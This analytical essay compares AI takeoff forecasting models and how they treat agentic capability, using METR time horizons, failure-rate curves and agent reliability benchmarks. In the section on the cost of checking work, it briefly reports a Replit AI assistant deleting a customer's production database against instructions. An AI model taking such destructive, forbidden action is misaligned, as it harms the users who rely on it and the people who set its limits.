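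The results also depend on how the model divides up work. *Takeoff speeds report* defines tasks as the smallest subtasks of a job and weights each by how much people earn while doing it. Suppose an analyst spends 95% of her paid time on searches, calculations and drafts, and 5% on deciding what to do next and noticing when something has gone wrong. An AI that does only the first part would count as automating 95% of her work. If all work were like hers, the formula would give a rise in output of between 20-fold and 8,000-fold, before equipment limits, because everyone moves immediately to the remaining 5%.

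That is plausible if the decisions can wait for whichever person is free. In a project where each step depends on the last, the AI has to stop until someone who understands the project has looked at it. Users of the model can lower ρ to make bottlenecks more severe, but the twentyfold minimum remains. A shortfall in agency that accounts for few working hours could reduce output much more than the formula allows.

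Davidson's argument about partly automating jobs suggests the opposite. Giving a presentation involves finding articles, planning, writing and checking, and an AI that can write only from a carefully formatted plan may save no time. In his example, there are 100 small tasks, and every job needs 90 of them. If employers can use AI only when it does 80 of a job's 90 tasks, nearly all jobs become automatable at about the same time, shortly before AI can do everything. If agency is the missing ability in most jobs, the 20% point moves up the compute scale along with the 100% point, and the gap may narrow instead of widening.

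Long tasks otherwise belong near the top of the scale. Davidson lists long-horizon training and a need for very high reliability, as in driving compared with drafting an email, among the reasons that some tasks may need more compute. These are the closest his model comes to representing an ability to work alone for a long time. He also notes that "AI may automate cognitive tasks without being agentic". He uses "agentic" there in a narrower sense, for systems that make plans and understand people and power, and argues that automation without such systems could be much less dangerous.

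A shortage of computing power to run AI systems rarely delays automation in the simulations. Davidson expects that by the time anyone can afford to train an AGI, there will be enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies. He therefore lets developers compensate for a smaller training run by giving the system more time to think, which he estimates could lower the training requirement by one to three OOMs. In one of his examples, OpenAI had a model generate 100 solutions to maths problems and selected the best, which improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger would have. Producing 100 finished versions of a month-long project is expensive, and picking the best may be as hard as doing the work. If so, extra thinking time helps less on long tasks than the evidence from maths suggests.

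Davidson states that the framework has no input for data or practice environments and that it "ignores lags between developing and deploying AIs". Both limitations bear directly on agents. He expected the lags to be short in AI research, which has no customers to reassure and fewer regulations. Because of the lags and the unmodelled work of gathering data, he still expected takeoff to last about 30% longer in general than the simulations show. He also put more probability on a takeoff of less than a year, mainly because progress might jump.

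### GATE

GATE has the same link between compute and tasks inside a model of the whole economy. Epoch AI's paper *GATE* (2025) calls effective compute a "sufficient statistic" for AI capabilities, meaning that anyone who knows this figure needs no other information to track them. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on three parameters: the initial share f₀, the effective compute T needed for full automation, and the FLOP gap Δ in OOMs. Between T/10^Δ and T, f rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

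f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

Here C is the effective compute of the largest run, adjusted for extra computation when the system is in use. If f₀ is 10%, T is 10³⁶ and Δ is 4, a system at 10³⁴ can do 55% of tasks. The share stays at 10% below 10³², so GATE's gap starts where automation begins to rise rather than at a fixed 20%.

*GATE* explicitly models the tradeoff between training compute and runtime compute. A system given ι times the usual runtime compute is as capable as one trained on ι^(1/m) times as much compute, where m is about 1 to 2. With m = 2, using 100 times the usual runtime compute has the same effect as a training run 10 times larger. GATE caps ι, so a model can't do a task far beyond its trained capability however long it runs.

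The number of "digital workers" on a task is the computation available for it divided by the computation one worker needs. That requirement rises steeply for tasks beyond the AI model's training. If a task calls for a training run ten times larger than any so far, and the exponent m is 2, each worker needs a hundred times as much computation. GATE divides spending among computers, research and everything else to maximize people's consumption over time, whereas Davidson assumed that investment would surge at "wake-up".

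GATE orders all tasks by difficulty, and a system that can do a given task can do every easier one, so the model cannot represent uneven skills. It also leaves out data availability and limits on how far work can run in parallel. The second omission is important for agents because GATE adds up digital workers as if a thousand of them could do a thousand days' work in a day, but the steps of a long project often have to be done in order.

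Epoch AI's documentation presents GATE's results as conditional on capabilities being "solely driven by increases in physical computation and better algorithms", and warns that they aren't Epoch's own forecasts. It recommends using GATE to study the general pattern of automation, since the specific numbers are much less reliable. A user can replace the straight line with any other function of compute, but compute is still the only input.

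### What a wider gap can represent

Critics of the Full Takeoff Model have objected to how its code ties early automation to late automation. Suppose a forecaster decides that long projects need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson assumed, but keeps the same estimate for the easiest 20% of tasks. The AGI requirement then rises to 10³⁹ and the gap to seven OOMs. Because the code places the 5% point below the 20% point by 0.36 of the gap, the requirement for 5% automation falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹. Raising the requirement for the hardest tasks therefore makes "wake-up" arrive about two and a half years earlier.

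Davidson ties the points together because he thinks tasks that bunch closely above 20% probably bunch closely below it too. That makes sense if one general property, such as how unevenly AI's skills develop, spreads out all tasks. It makes little sense for agency, because the difficulty of a month-long project doesn't make a short question easier. Changing the code so that the early points stay fixed removes the effect and lengthens takeoff in this example from 8.6 to 11 years. The objection is correct, but it applies to a convenient formula that anyone can replace.

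The opposite case has the same problem. If a technique needing little extra compute could turn a system that does 20% of tasks into one that does all of them, the gap would shrink to almost nothing. The code then raises the 5% and 10% points towards the 20% point, which delays "wake-up" by three years even though the forecaster's beliefs about early automation have not changed.

Another criticism concerns Davidson's finding that a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner if the AGI requirement stays the same. This is true by construction in the model, since a wider gap lowers the 20% point and lets AI help with research earlier. In reality, whatever slows takeoff may also change other inputs. For example, if late tasks are hard because AI fits badly into existing work, AI labour may also be a poorer substitute for researchers. With a gap of seven OOMs, more severe research bottlenecks and no option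 to trade training for thinking time, the model predicts a slower takeoff and later AGI. A forecaster who widens the gap because of concerns about agency also has to raise the AGI requirement, since widening the gap alone makes full automation arrive earlier.

Davidson's own argument for a wide gap is that AI's skills are uneven. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimates that people have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, mostly in farming, with methods that fell far short of automating all of it. AI might likewise do a fifth of today's work by exploiting its speed, memory and vast training data, then need far more compute for tasks where those advantages matter less. He points out that the comparisons with brain size don't account for this unevenness because they are based on a one-dimensional view of intelligence. He gives a 40%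 chance that takeoff lasts more than five years, and he finds it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from the model unless he assumes AGI needs at least 10³⁸ FLOP.

The framework can account for hard tasks because a forecaster can place long projects higher on the scale, as long as more of the same inputs would eventually let AI complete them.

The answer fails if agency depends on an input that grows separately, such as realistic practice environments or feedback from projects that take months. Critics have described a world in which easy tasks are soon automated, a shortage of good data blocks the rest, and investment falls. Takeoff then takes a long time even though AGI doesn't require an enormous amount of compute. Adding OOMs to the gap can reproduce this delay, but AI researchers in the simulation then shorten it by speeding up the growth of effective compute, whereas they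 would shorten the real delay only if they also sped up the missing input.

More compute might help supply training environments, since AI can write them and much of the cost of training in them goes to computation. Feedback from a six-month project is harder to speed up. Davidson recognized this problem and suggested that a fuller framework could have a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or with better data and environments. He noted that takeoff would be slower if the data and environments took long to build and faster if they didn't. He also noted that the supply of high-quality data, unlike compute, wasn't already doubling every one to three years.

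## What agentic capability is: task length, reliability and autonomy

Agentic capability covers three properties, so a forecaster who wanted to add it to a takeoff model would first have to decide what to measure. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the longest job the system can finish. Reliability is how often the system succeeds. Autonomy is how little human help it needs during the job.

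A system can have any two of these properties without the third. Software that sorts a company's invoices may run unsupervised and almost never make a mistake, but its tasks are short, since each invoice would take a clerk only a minute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), OpenAI's o3 worked without human help and finished several tasks that take skilled people more than four hours, but it was unreliable, succeeding only half the time on tasks of just under two hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes a coding agent that lacked autonomy. A physicist supervised it as it wrote scientific software, and noticed that one of the physical calculations was invalid even though the code had passed its numerical tests.

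The three properties also trade off against each other. An agent can finish longer jobs if its user accepts more failures or gives it more help, so a measurement of task length means little unless the tester fixes the success rate and the amount of help.

### How METR measures time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time without human help. This is unrelated to the "horizon length" in Bio Anchors, which describes training data.

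Kwa and colleagues at METR developed the method and assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One task of about an hour is to work out the rules for converting data between two formats from examples and write a program that applies them. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30.

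The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. They collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow person. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to success against the logarithm of task length. In terms of task length t, the curve is:

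P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, T₈₀ = T₅₀ × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at success rates such as 95%.

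In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein explains why the method measures task length instead of difficulty. AI models can solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can, yet they often fail at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. A test made of increasingly hard questions misses this weakness. The method times people who already have the relevant expertise, so the result depends much less on knowledge and is closer to a count of the actions a task requires, which Rein tentatively connects with agency.

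The separation between expertise and the ability to handle long projects is imperfect. One of METR's long tasks is to find two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of an old cryptographic algorithm. Rein says this task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions, so an agent that handles long projects well could still fail it for lack of knowledge.

### What a time horizon leaves out

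An agent's four-hour time horizon refers to human working time, and the agent itself may finish in minutes or run all night. An employer also can't assume that the agent would replace four hours of an employee's work. Kwa and colleagues compared people's speed at fixing problems in METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. By that comparison, a task that takes a contractor four hours would take someone who knows the code 13 to 48 minutes.

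METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Software can score all of them, few involve other people or agents, and resources are rarely scarce. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their scores improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks.

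Rein gives three reasons for the focus on software. It is relevant to the dangers METR studies, AI developers concentrate on it, and its results are easy to check. He accepts that this focus may overstate what agents can do in fields developers have neglected.

The tidiness of METR's test tasks matters most for autonomy. An agent in these tests gets no help, but its instructions are clear and software can check its result. In an office, someone may have to explain what the client wants, settle a disagreement between two departments or judge whether a report is good enough. A time horizon therefore shows how well an agent works alone on tasks that need little help.

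### A constant rate of failure

A simple model connects length with reliability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, again counted in human working time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, which gives:

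P(success) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

The 50% horizon is now a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. To find the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, solve for t:

t = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

For p = 0.8, this gives 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For p = 0.99, it gives 0.0145, or about 1/69. An agent that succeeds half the time on 69-minute tasks could do only tasks of about one minute with 99% reliability.

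The same calculation works with steps in place of minutes. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step wrong with probability ε, and any error ruins the result. The probability of success is then (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, it falls to 50% after about 69 steps. With a 0.1% error rate, it falls to 50% after about 693 steps, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows a task about ten times longer at the same success rate. Completing 69 steps with 99% reliability would require an error rate of about one in 6,900.

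Agents can complete longer tasks if they correct some of their errors. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises the task length it can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. Agents seem to have become better at this. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later o1. The comparison is rough because o1 was failing at harder tasks, and it gave up too early in half of its failures.

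Ord's model fitted the data available in early 2025 fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which Ord's model predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. He compared the curves by eye and called for a formal test.

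The people METR timed did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. They may have been better at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord also points out that the group mixed stronger and weaker workers, which would produce the same pattern even if each person's failure rate were constant.

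If the model were right, an agent would reach high reliability a predictable time after reaching 50% reliability. The 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the doubling time at four to seven months, so an agent would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length two to three and a half years after reaching 50%.

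### Claude Opus 4.5 and the variation between tasks

A constant failure rate fits the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 poorly. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Given that 50% horizon, a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured figure. Conversely, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes implies a 50% horizon of only 84 minutes. Opus 4.5 failed more short tasks and completed more long ones than a constant failure rate would predict.

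Variation between tasks can explain this, even if the agent's failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose that at every length 40% of tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and 60% are easier, with a half-life of 18 hours. At 27 minutes, the agent completes 54% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easier ones, for an average of 80%. At 4 hours 49 minutes, it fails nearly all the hard tasks but completes 83% of the easier ones, for an average of 50%. Both averages match the measurements. The average curve flattens because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier group.

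Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote, and METR's data support it. Kwa and colleagues report that tasks of the same human length vary widely in difficulty for AI models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Drew Nguyen and William Fithian's analysis of repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. If chance errors caused most failures, mixed results would be more common.

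In the example, the agent's 80% horizon is almost six hours on the easier tasks and ten minutes on the hard ones, so the average of 27 minutes is inaccurate for both. An employer who could tell the tasks apart could give the agent easier tasks that take a person most of a day. Human working time would also be a poor choice for GATE's single scale of difficulty if some ten-minute tasks are harder for an agent than some six-hour ones.

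Estimates of time horizons at very high reliability depend almost entirely on the curve a forecaster chooses. Three curves that all put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon close to 4 hours 49 minutes give very different 99% horizons.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Two groups of tasks, as in the example | 28 minutes | 1 minute |
| METR's logistic curve through both measured horizons | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |

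Another explanation for the miss is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because the early steps determine whether they have understood it. According to Zhao, Ord moved to this view in February 2026. Zhao proves that the success curve alone can't establish that failure rates fall during a task. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, some mixture of tasks, each with a constant failure rate, produces exactly the same logistic curve. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is about a tenth.

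Repeated attempts can test whether the failure rate is constant during a task. If it is, the chance that two independent attempts both succeed equals the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. The length at which both attempts succeed half the time should then be half the 50% horizon, however much tasks differ, provided the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length. If failure rates fell during a task, this two-attempt horizon would be even shorter. For Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, Zhao estimates that it is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.4, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 1.7.

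That result suggests that failure rates rise with task length, either because errors build up or because longer tasks are harder per minute of human time. It is uncertain, because when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed, none of the ten leading models in METR's newer release showed a clear departure from a constant failure rate. The analysis also assumes that repeated attempts are independent, which Zhao can't confirm from the data, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao then checked.

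The size of the original prediction error is also uncertain. Zhao's processing of the public data gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 132 minutes on the original tasks, less than half METR's figure, and implies an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes. Ord's model would predict 42 minutes, which is a much smaller error. On the newer tasks, the 80% horizon is 52 minutes, compared with a prediction of 95. All three analyses put the 80% horizon below the prediction, but the threefold gap is too uncertain for a forecaster to rely on.

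### Measuring reliability directly

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose each completes an average of 60 of a company's 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 60, while the second has a 60% chance of completing any given task on each attempt. The company can rely on the first agent for those 60 tasks, but it can't fully rely on the second for any task.

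*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes 12 measures of such differences. Its measure of outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it. One of the paper's examples, an airline's customer-service agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five, would score 0.04.

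The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because those contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of data and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

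| Property | What Rabanser and colleagues tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs stay the same when an agent repeats a task | Low for outcomes and costs, with little improvement in newer models |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | High for failures and formats, but very uneven for rewording |
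| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matches its results | Better estimates of overall success, but no clear gain on GAIA in telling successes from failures |
| Safety | How often agents break rules and how much harm results | Fewer violations in recent models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because averaging could hide rare disasters. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, where agents choose from a fixed set of actions, and barely visible on GAIA, where they search the open web. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues interpret as a weakness in planning.

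When an agent does some tasks better than others, an employer can benefit by giving it only the tasks it does well, but someone has to know in advance which those are. The agents' own confidence is a weak guide on open-ended work, and its poor result on GAIA for telling successes from failures limits this benefit.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a website that presents these results, concludes that scaling alone will not solve the reliability problem. One reason it gives is that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. This may be partly due to how the researchers calculate consistency. An agent that fails every attempt scores 1, and an agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten scores the same as one that succeeds on nine in ten. A weak model can therefore look consistent by failing every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this as the likely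 reason some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks.

The tests also compare commercial models that differ in size, training and release date, so they can't isolate the effect of more compute. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, and the researchers haven't yet tested leading commercial ones such as Claude Code. The results are good evidence that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy on these two benchmarks, but weaker evidence about what more compute would do.

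Some critics object that reliability needs no separate measure, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true at the limit, but reply that agents are far from it on realistic tasks. In takeoff forecasts, the objection is stronger for the end of takeoff than for the beginning, because an AI that could do every task would have to be reliable, but the date when AI begins to speed up research depends on agents that still fail fairly often.

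### The cost of checking an agent's work

An agent's autonomy depends partly on how easily people can find its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable on its own if nobody can predict its failures. They think human review explains why coding assistants spread so widely despite their errors. Giving an agent permission to act alone doesn't make it autonomous in this sense. For example, an AI assistant from the software company Replit had enough access to delete a customer's production database, and did so despite instructions not to.

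Malo and colleagues list the work that remains when agents write a company's software, including checking it, maintaining it and dealing with failures. They leave open whether better agents will reduce the cost of this work as they reduce the cost of writing code. They propose a test in which researchers would record each project's human time and other costs.

An agent can be quite reliable and still save little human time. Suppose a job takes an engineer ten hours, and an agent does it correctly 90% of the time. If the engineer can check the result in two hours and redoes the failures herself, she spends three hours on the job on average. If the errors are as hard to spot as the physicist's invalid calculation and checking takes eight hours, she spends nine hours on average and saves only one. If she still checks everything, raising the agent's success rate to 99% only reduces her average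 to 8.1 hours. To save much more, she has to be able to stop checking, and the success rate required for that depends on how much damage an unnoticed mistake would do.

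## The AI Futures Model, where task length sets the compute requirement

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE start from a guess about how much effective compute full automation requires, and anything they imply about agents follows from that guess. The AI Futures Model instead starts from a measurement of agents, METR's time horizon, and uses it to estimate how much effective compute a system would need to take over an AI company's coding. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project built the model with colleagues, released it in December 2025 and revised it several times in 2026.

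The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. By the AI Futures Project's definition, an AI qualifies if today's leading AI company could dismiss its human coders, rely on the AI, and progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The AI may use at most 5% of the company's compute. Without that limit, a developer could claim the milestone by running a weaker agent thousands of times on each task. One reader imagined an Automated Coder that exists in 2031 but costs too much to deploy until 2035. One of the model's creators replied that by their definition it arrives in 2035, and that what exists in 2031 is a very expensive imitation.

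### Replacing dates with effective compute

METR plots each AI model's time horizon against its release date. The simplest way to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive is to extend the trend to the time horizon it would need. This works only if the causes of progress keep growing at the same rate. Limits on chips, investment or energy could slow the trend, and AI that helps with research could speed it up.

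The AI Futures Model therefore relates the time horizon to effective compute. It simulates how effective compute grows when only people do the research, then uses that path to convert each date into an amount of effective compute. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows by one OOM a year. Each doubling then requires a third of an OOM of effective compute. If effective compute later grows half as fast, the horizon will double every eight months.

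The next step extends the converted trend to the required horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, and a required horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, is 12 doublings longer. At a third of an OOM per doubling, the Automated Coder needs about four OOMs more effective compute than Opus 4.5. One of the model's authors has also estimated the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at four OOMs. Because the result is relative to current systems, the forecaster doesn't need an absolute requirement such as Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP.

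A separate S-shaped curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. Its position is set so that it reaches 100% at the Automated Coder's effective compute and matches an estimate of current uplift at today's level. In the original version, the median estimate was that AI helped as much as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. The curve levels off at 105% by default, because an S-curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would never reach it. The time horizon is used only to locate the 100% point. Between now and the Automated Coder, the S-shaped curve determines how much AI speeds up research.

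The original conversion from dates to effective compute assumed that current progress matched what people would achieve alone, an error that grew as AI became more useful. Suppose that, with AI's help, effective compute grew by 1.2 OOMs in the year when the horizon doubled three times. Each doubling then takes 0.4 OOMs, and 12 doublings take 4.8 OOMs instead of four. In such cases, the original method set the requirement too low and predicted the Automated Coder too early. The AI Futures Project corrected the error in August 2026.

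### Coding labour and research taste

Automated coding speeds up research much as it does in Davidson's model, but with tighter bottlenecks. Davidson's bottleneck parameter, ρ, defaults to −2 instead of −0.5. If AI can do 56% of tasks, unlimited AI labour multiplies total coding labour by at most 3.4, compared with about 12 under Davidson's setting. The model then takes roughly the square root of this multiplier, because a hundred coders working in parallel don't finish a project a hundred times sooner than one. Faster coding also helps less when the company lacks the compute to run its experiments.

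Research taste is the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model treats it as a second function of the same effective compute. In the original settings, a median researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations higher, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. AI taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations of human taste with each OOM of effective compute. When the AI surpasses a researcher's taste, the company uses the AI's judgement instead. The benefit is small while the AI surpasses only the weakest researchers, and it grows as the AI overtakes the rest. Research taste multiplied by the rate of experiments gives the total research effort, which raises software efficiency and therefore effective compute.

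The Superhuman AI Researcher comes after the Automated Coder. It also matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all human researchers obsolete. The scale for taste becomes speculative beyond that point. In the model, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who has studied the model closely, said he had no idea whether that is realistic. One of the model's authors replied that taste flattens towards a limit, and that a survey of 12 people roughly supported the assumption within the human range.

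Because coding and taste have separate curves, they can improve at different speeds, which GATE's single order of difficulty doesn't allow. The forecaster chooses how good AI taste will be when the Automated Coder arrives and how fast that taste improves. Once these are set, effective compute alone determines both skills. Kwa has also suggested that coding and taste might be two ends of one range, from small tasks to large ones. If he is right, taste in the model is partly the ability to handle long projects.

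### The settings that represent agency

Forecasters express their beliefs about agents through four settings. The present doubling time is how long time horizons currently take to double, and its original median was 5.5 months. The required horizon is the length of task the Automated Coder must be able to complete with 80% reliability. The difficulty factor determines whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less growth in effective compute than the one before. An optional gap adds to the effective compute needed after the system reaches the required horizon.

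Forecasters disagree widely about the required horizon. Kokotajlo's median was three years in December 2025, while another median from the project was about 125 years of human work. He asked whether a horizon of one month might be enough, or whether it would take 100 years. A century makes more sense as an allowance for what METR's tidy tasks leave out than as the length of a coding task, since an agent with a one-year horizon on clear, automatically scored problems might still do badly on a messy project that lasts a month. The choice also matters less than it seems to if the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, because going from one year to 125 takes seven more doublings, or just over two years at four months each.

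The difficulty factor has a much larger effect because it compounds. Suppose the next doubling takes five months and effective compute grows steadily. With a factor of 0.9, the next five doublings take 5, 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 and 3.28 months, or 20.5 months in total. The total is 25 months with a factor of 1 and 30.5 months with a factor of 1.1.

| Difficulty factor | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
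|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20.5 months | 3.7 years |
| 1.0 | 25 months | 8.3 years |
| 1.1 | 30.5 months | 24 years |

Over five doublings, a 32-fold increase in the horizon, the three cases differ by only ten months, which measurement noise could hide. Over 20 doublings, they differ by two decades. With a factor of 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, because the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum never exceeds 50 months.

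The AI Futures Project prefers a factor below 1. If some future AI outperforms people on coding tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. Later doublings may also require fewer new skills, since an agent that can run a six-month project probably has most of the skills it needs for a year-long one.

Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, as they would if the factor were below 1. Kokotajlo leans against that explanation because scores on other benchmarks have also risen faster, and nobody expects those to grow towards infinity. He thinks it more likely that companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning from 2024 and will have to slow the expansion once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute.

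The gap setting is the most direct way to represent an agency lag. A forecaster who thinks METR's tasks leave out an important skill can add an OOM or two for it. But forecasters can't estimate the size of the gap from the time-horizon data, so they have to guess it, as Davidson had to do for his whole scale.

### How far the date moves

Kwa argued that the model depends too heavily on the difficulty factor. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), he reported that changing this factor alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the factor well.

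Kokotajlo agreed with most of the criticism and wished for a better way to ground the forecasts. He pointed out that the range has no real upper end, since a factor above 1 can delay the Automated Coder indefinitely. With his own settings and a factor of 1, the model gave 2035, close to the 2034 he had reported in December. With a doubling time of four months as well, it gave 2030. Another reader set the factor to 1 on the model's website and got 2042, presumably because the other settings were different.

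Part of this range comes from changing one setting while holding fixed another that should change with it. A commenter argued that the case for a factor below 1 is about how capability relates to METR's measure, and gives no reason to expect capability itself to grow faster. The commenter therefore asked why a lower factor should bring the Automated Coder closer. One of the model's authors replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that a system is an Automated Coder, so the relationship between horizon and effective compute is the right thing to model.

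In the table above, 20 doublings with a factor of 0.9 take as much effective compute as 8.8 doublings with a factor of 1. A forecaster who is confident about the amount of compute but unsure of the factor should therefore describe the same system as having a horizon a million times today's if the factor is 0.9 and about 440 times today's if it is 1. Kokotajlo conceded something similar in December, saying that a steady exponential requires a different interpretation of the horizon and perhaps a different requirement for the Automated Coder. The swing from 2028 to 2049 thus overstates the uncertainty of someone who adjusts the required horizon along with the factor, but it is a fair measure for someone who has fixed the required horizon, as the model asks its users to do.

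Assumptions unrelated to agency also move the date by years. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, along with an earlier timelines model. With median settings, the earlier model predicted a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone, in January 2027. The new model predicted it in December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and revised estimates of the time-horizon trend and other settings each added about a year.

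Lifland adjusted the model's output to get his own forecast. In December he moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because it assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. He expected a data shortage to cause some delay if synthetic data proved hard to rely on. His distribution ran from mid-2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th.

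### Kwa's model without time horizons

Kwa's alternative has eight parameters, where the AI Futures Model has 33. It drops the time horizon and directly predicts f, the share of AI research and development that AI can do. With L for human labour, C for compute and S for software efficiency, the model is:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C × S))^v)

H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work. As in Davidson's model, automation multiplies the human labour on each remaining task by 1/(1 − f). The exponents α and ζ describe how much extra labour and compute speed up research, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The parameter v sets how fast automation rises with effective compute, and is the model's closest equivalent to an assumption about agency.

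Going from 50% to 99% automation takes a 99^(1/v)-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa considered values of 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2, which give increases from about a thousandfold to about 240-millionfold. If 1/v is 3, the increase is 970,000-fold, or six OOMs. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, six OOMs take a little over five years.

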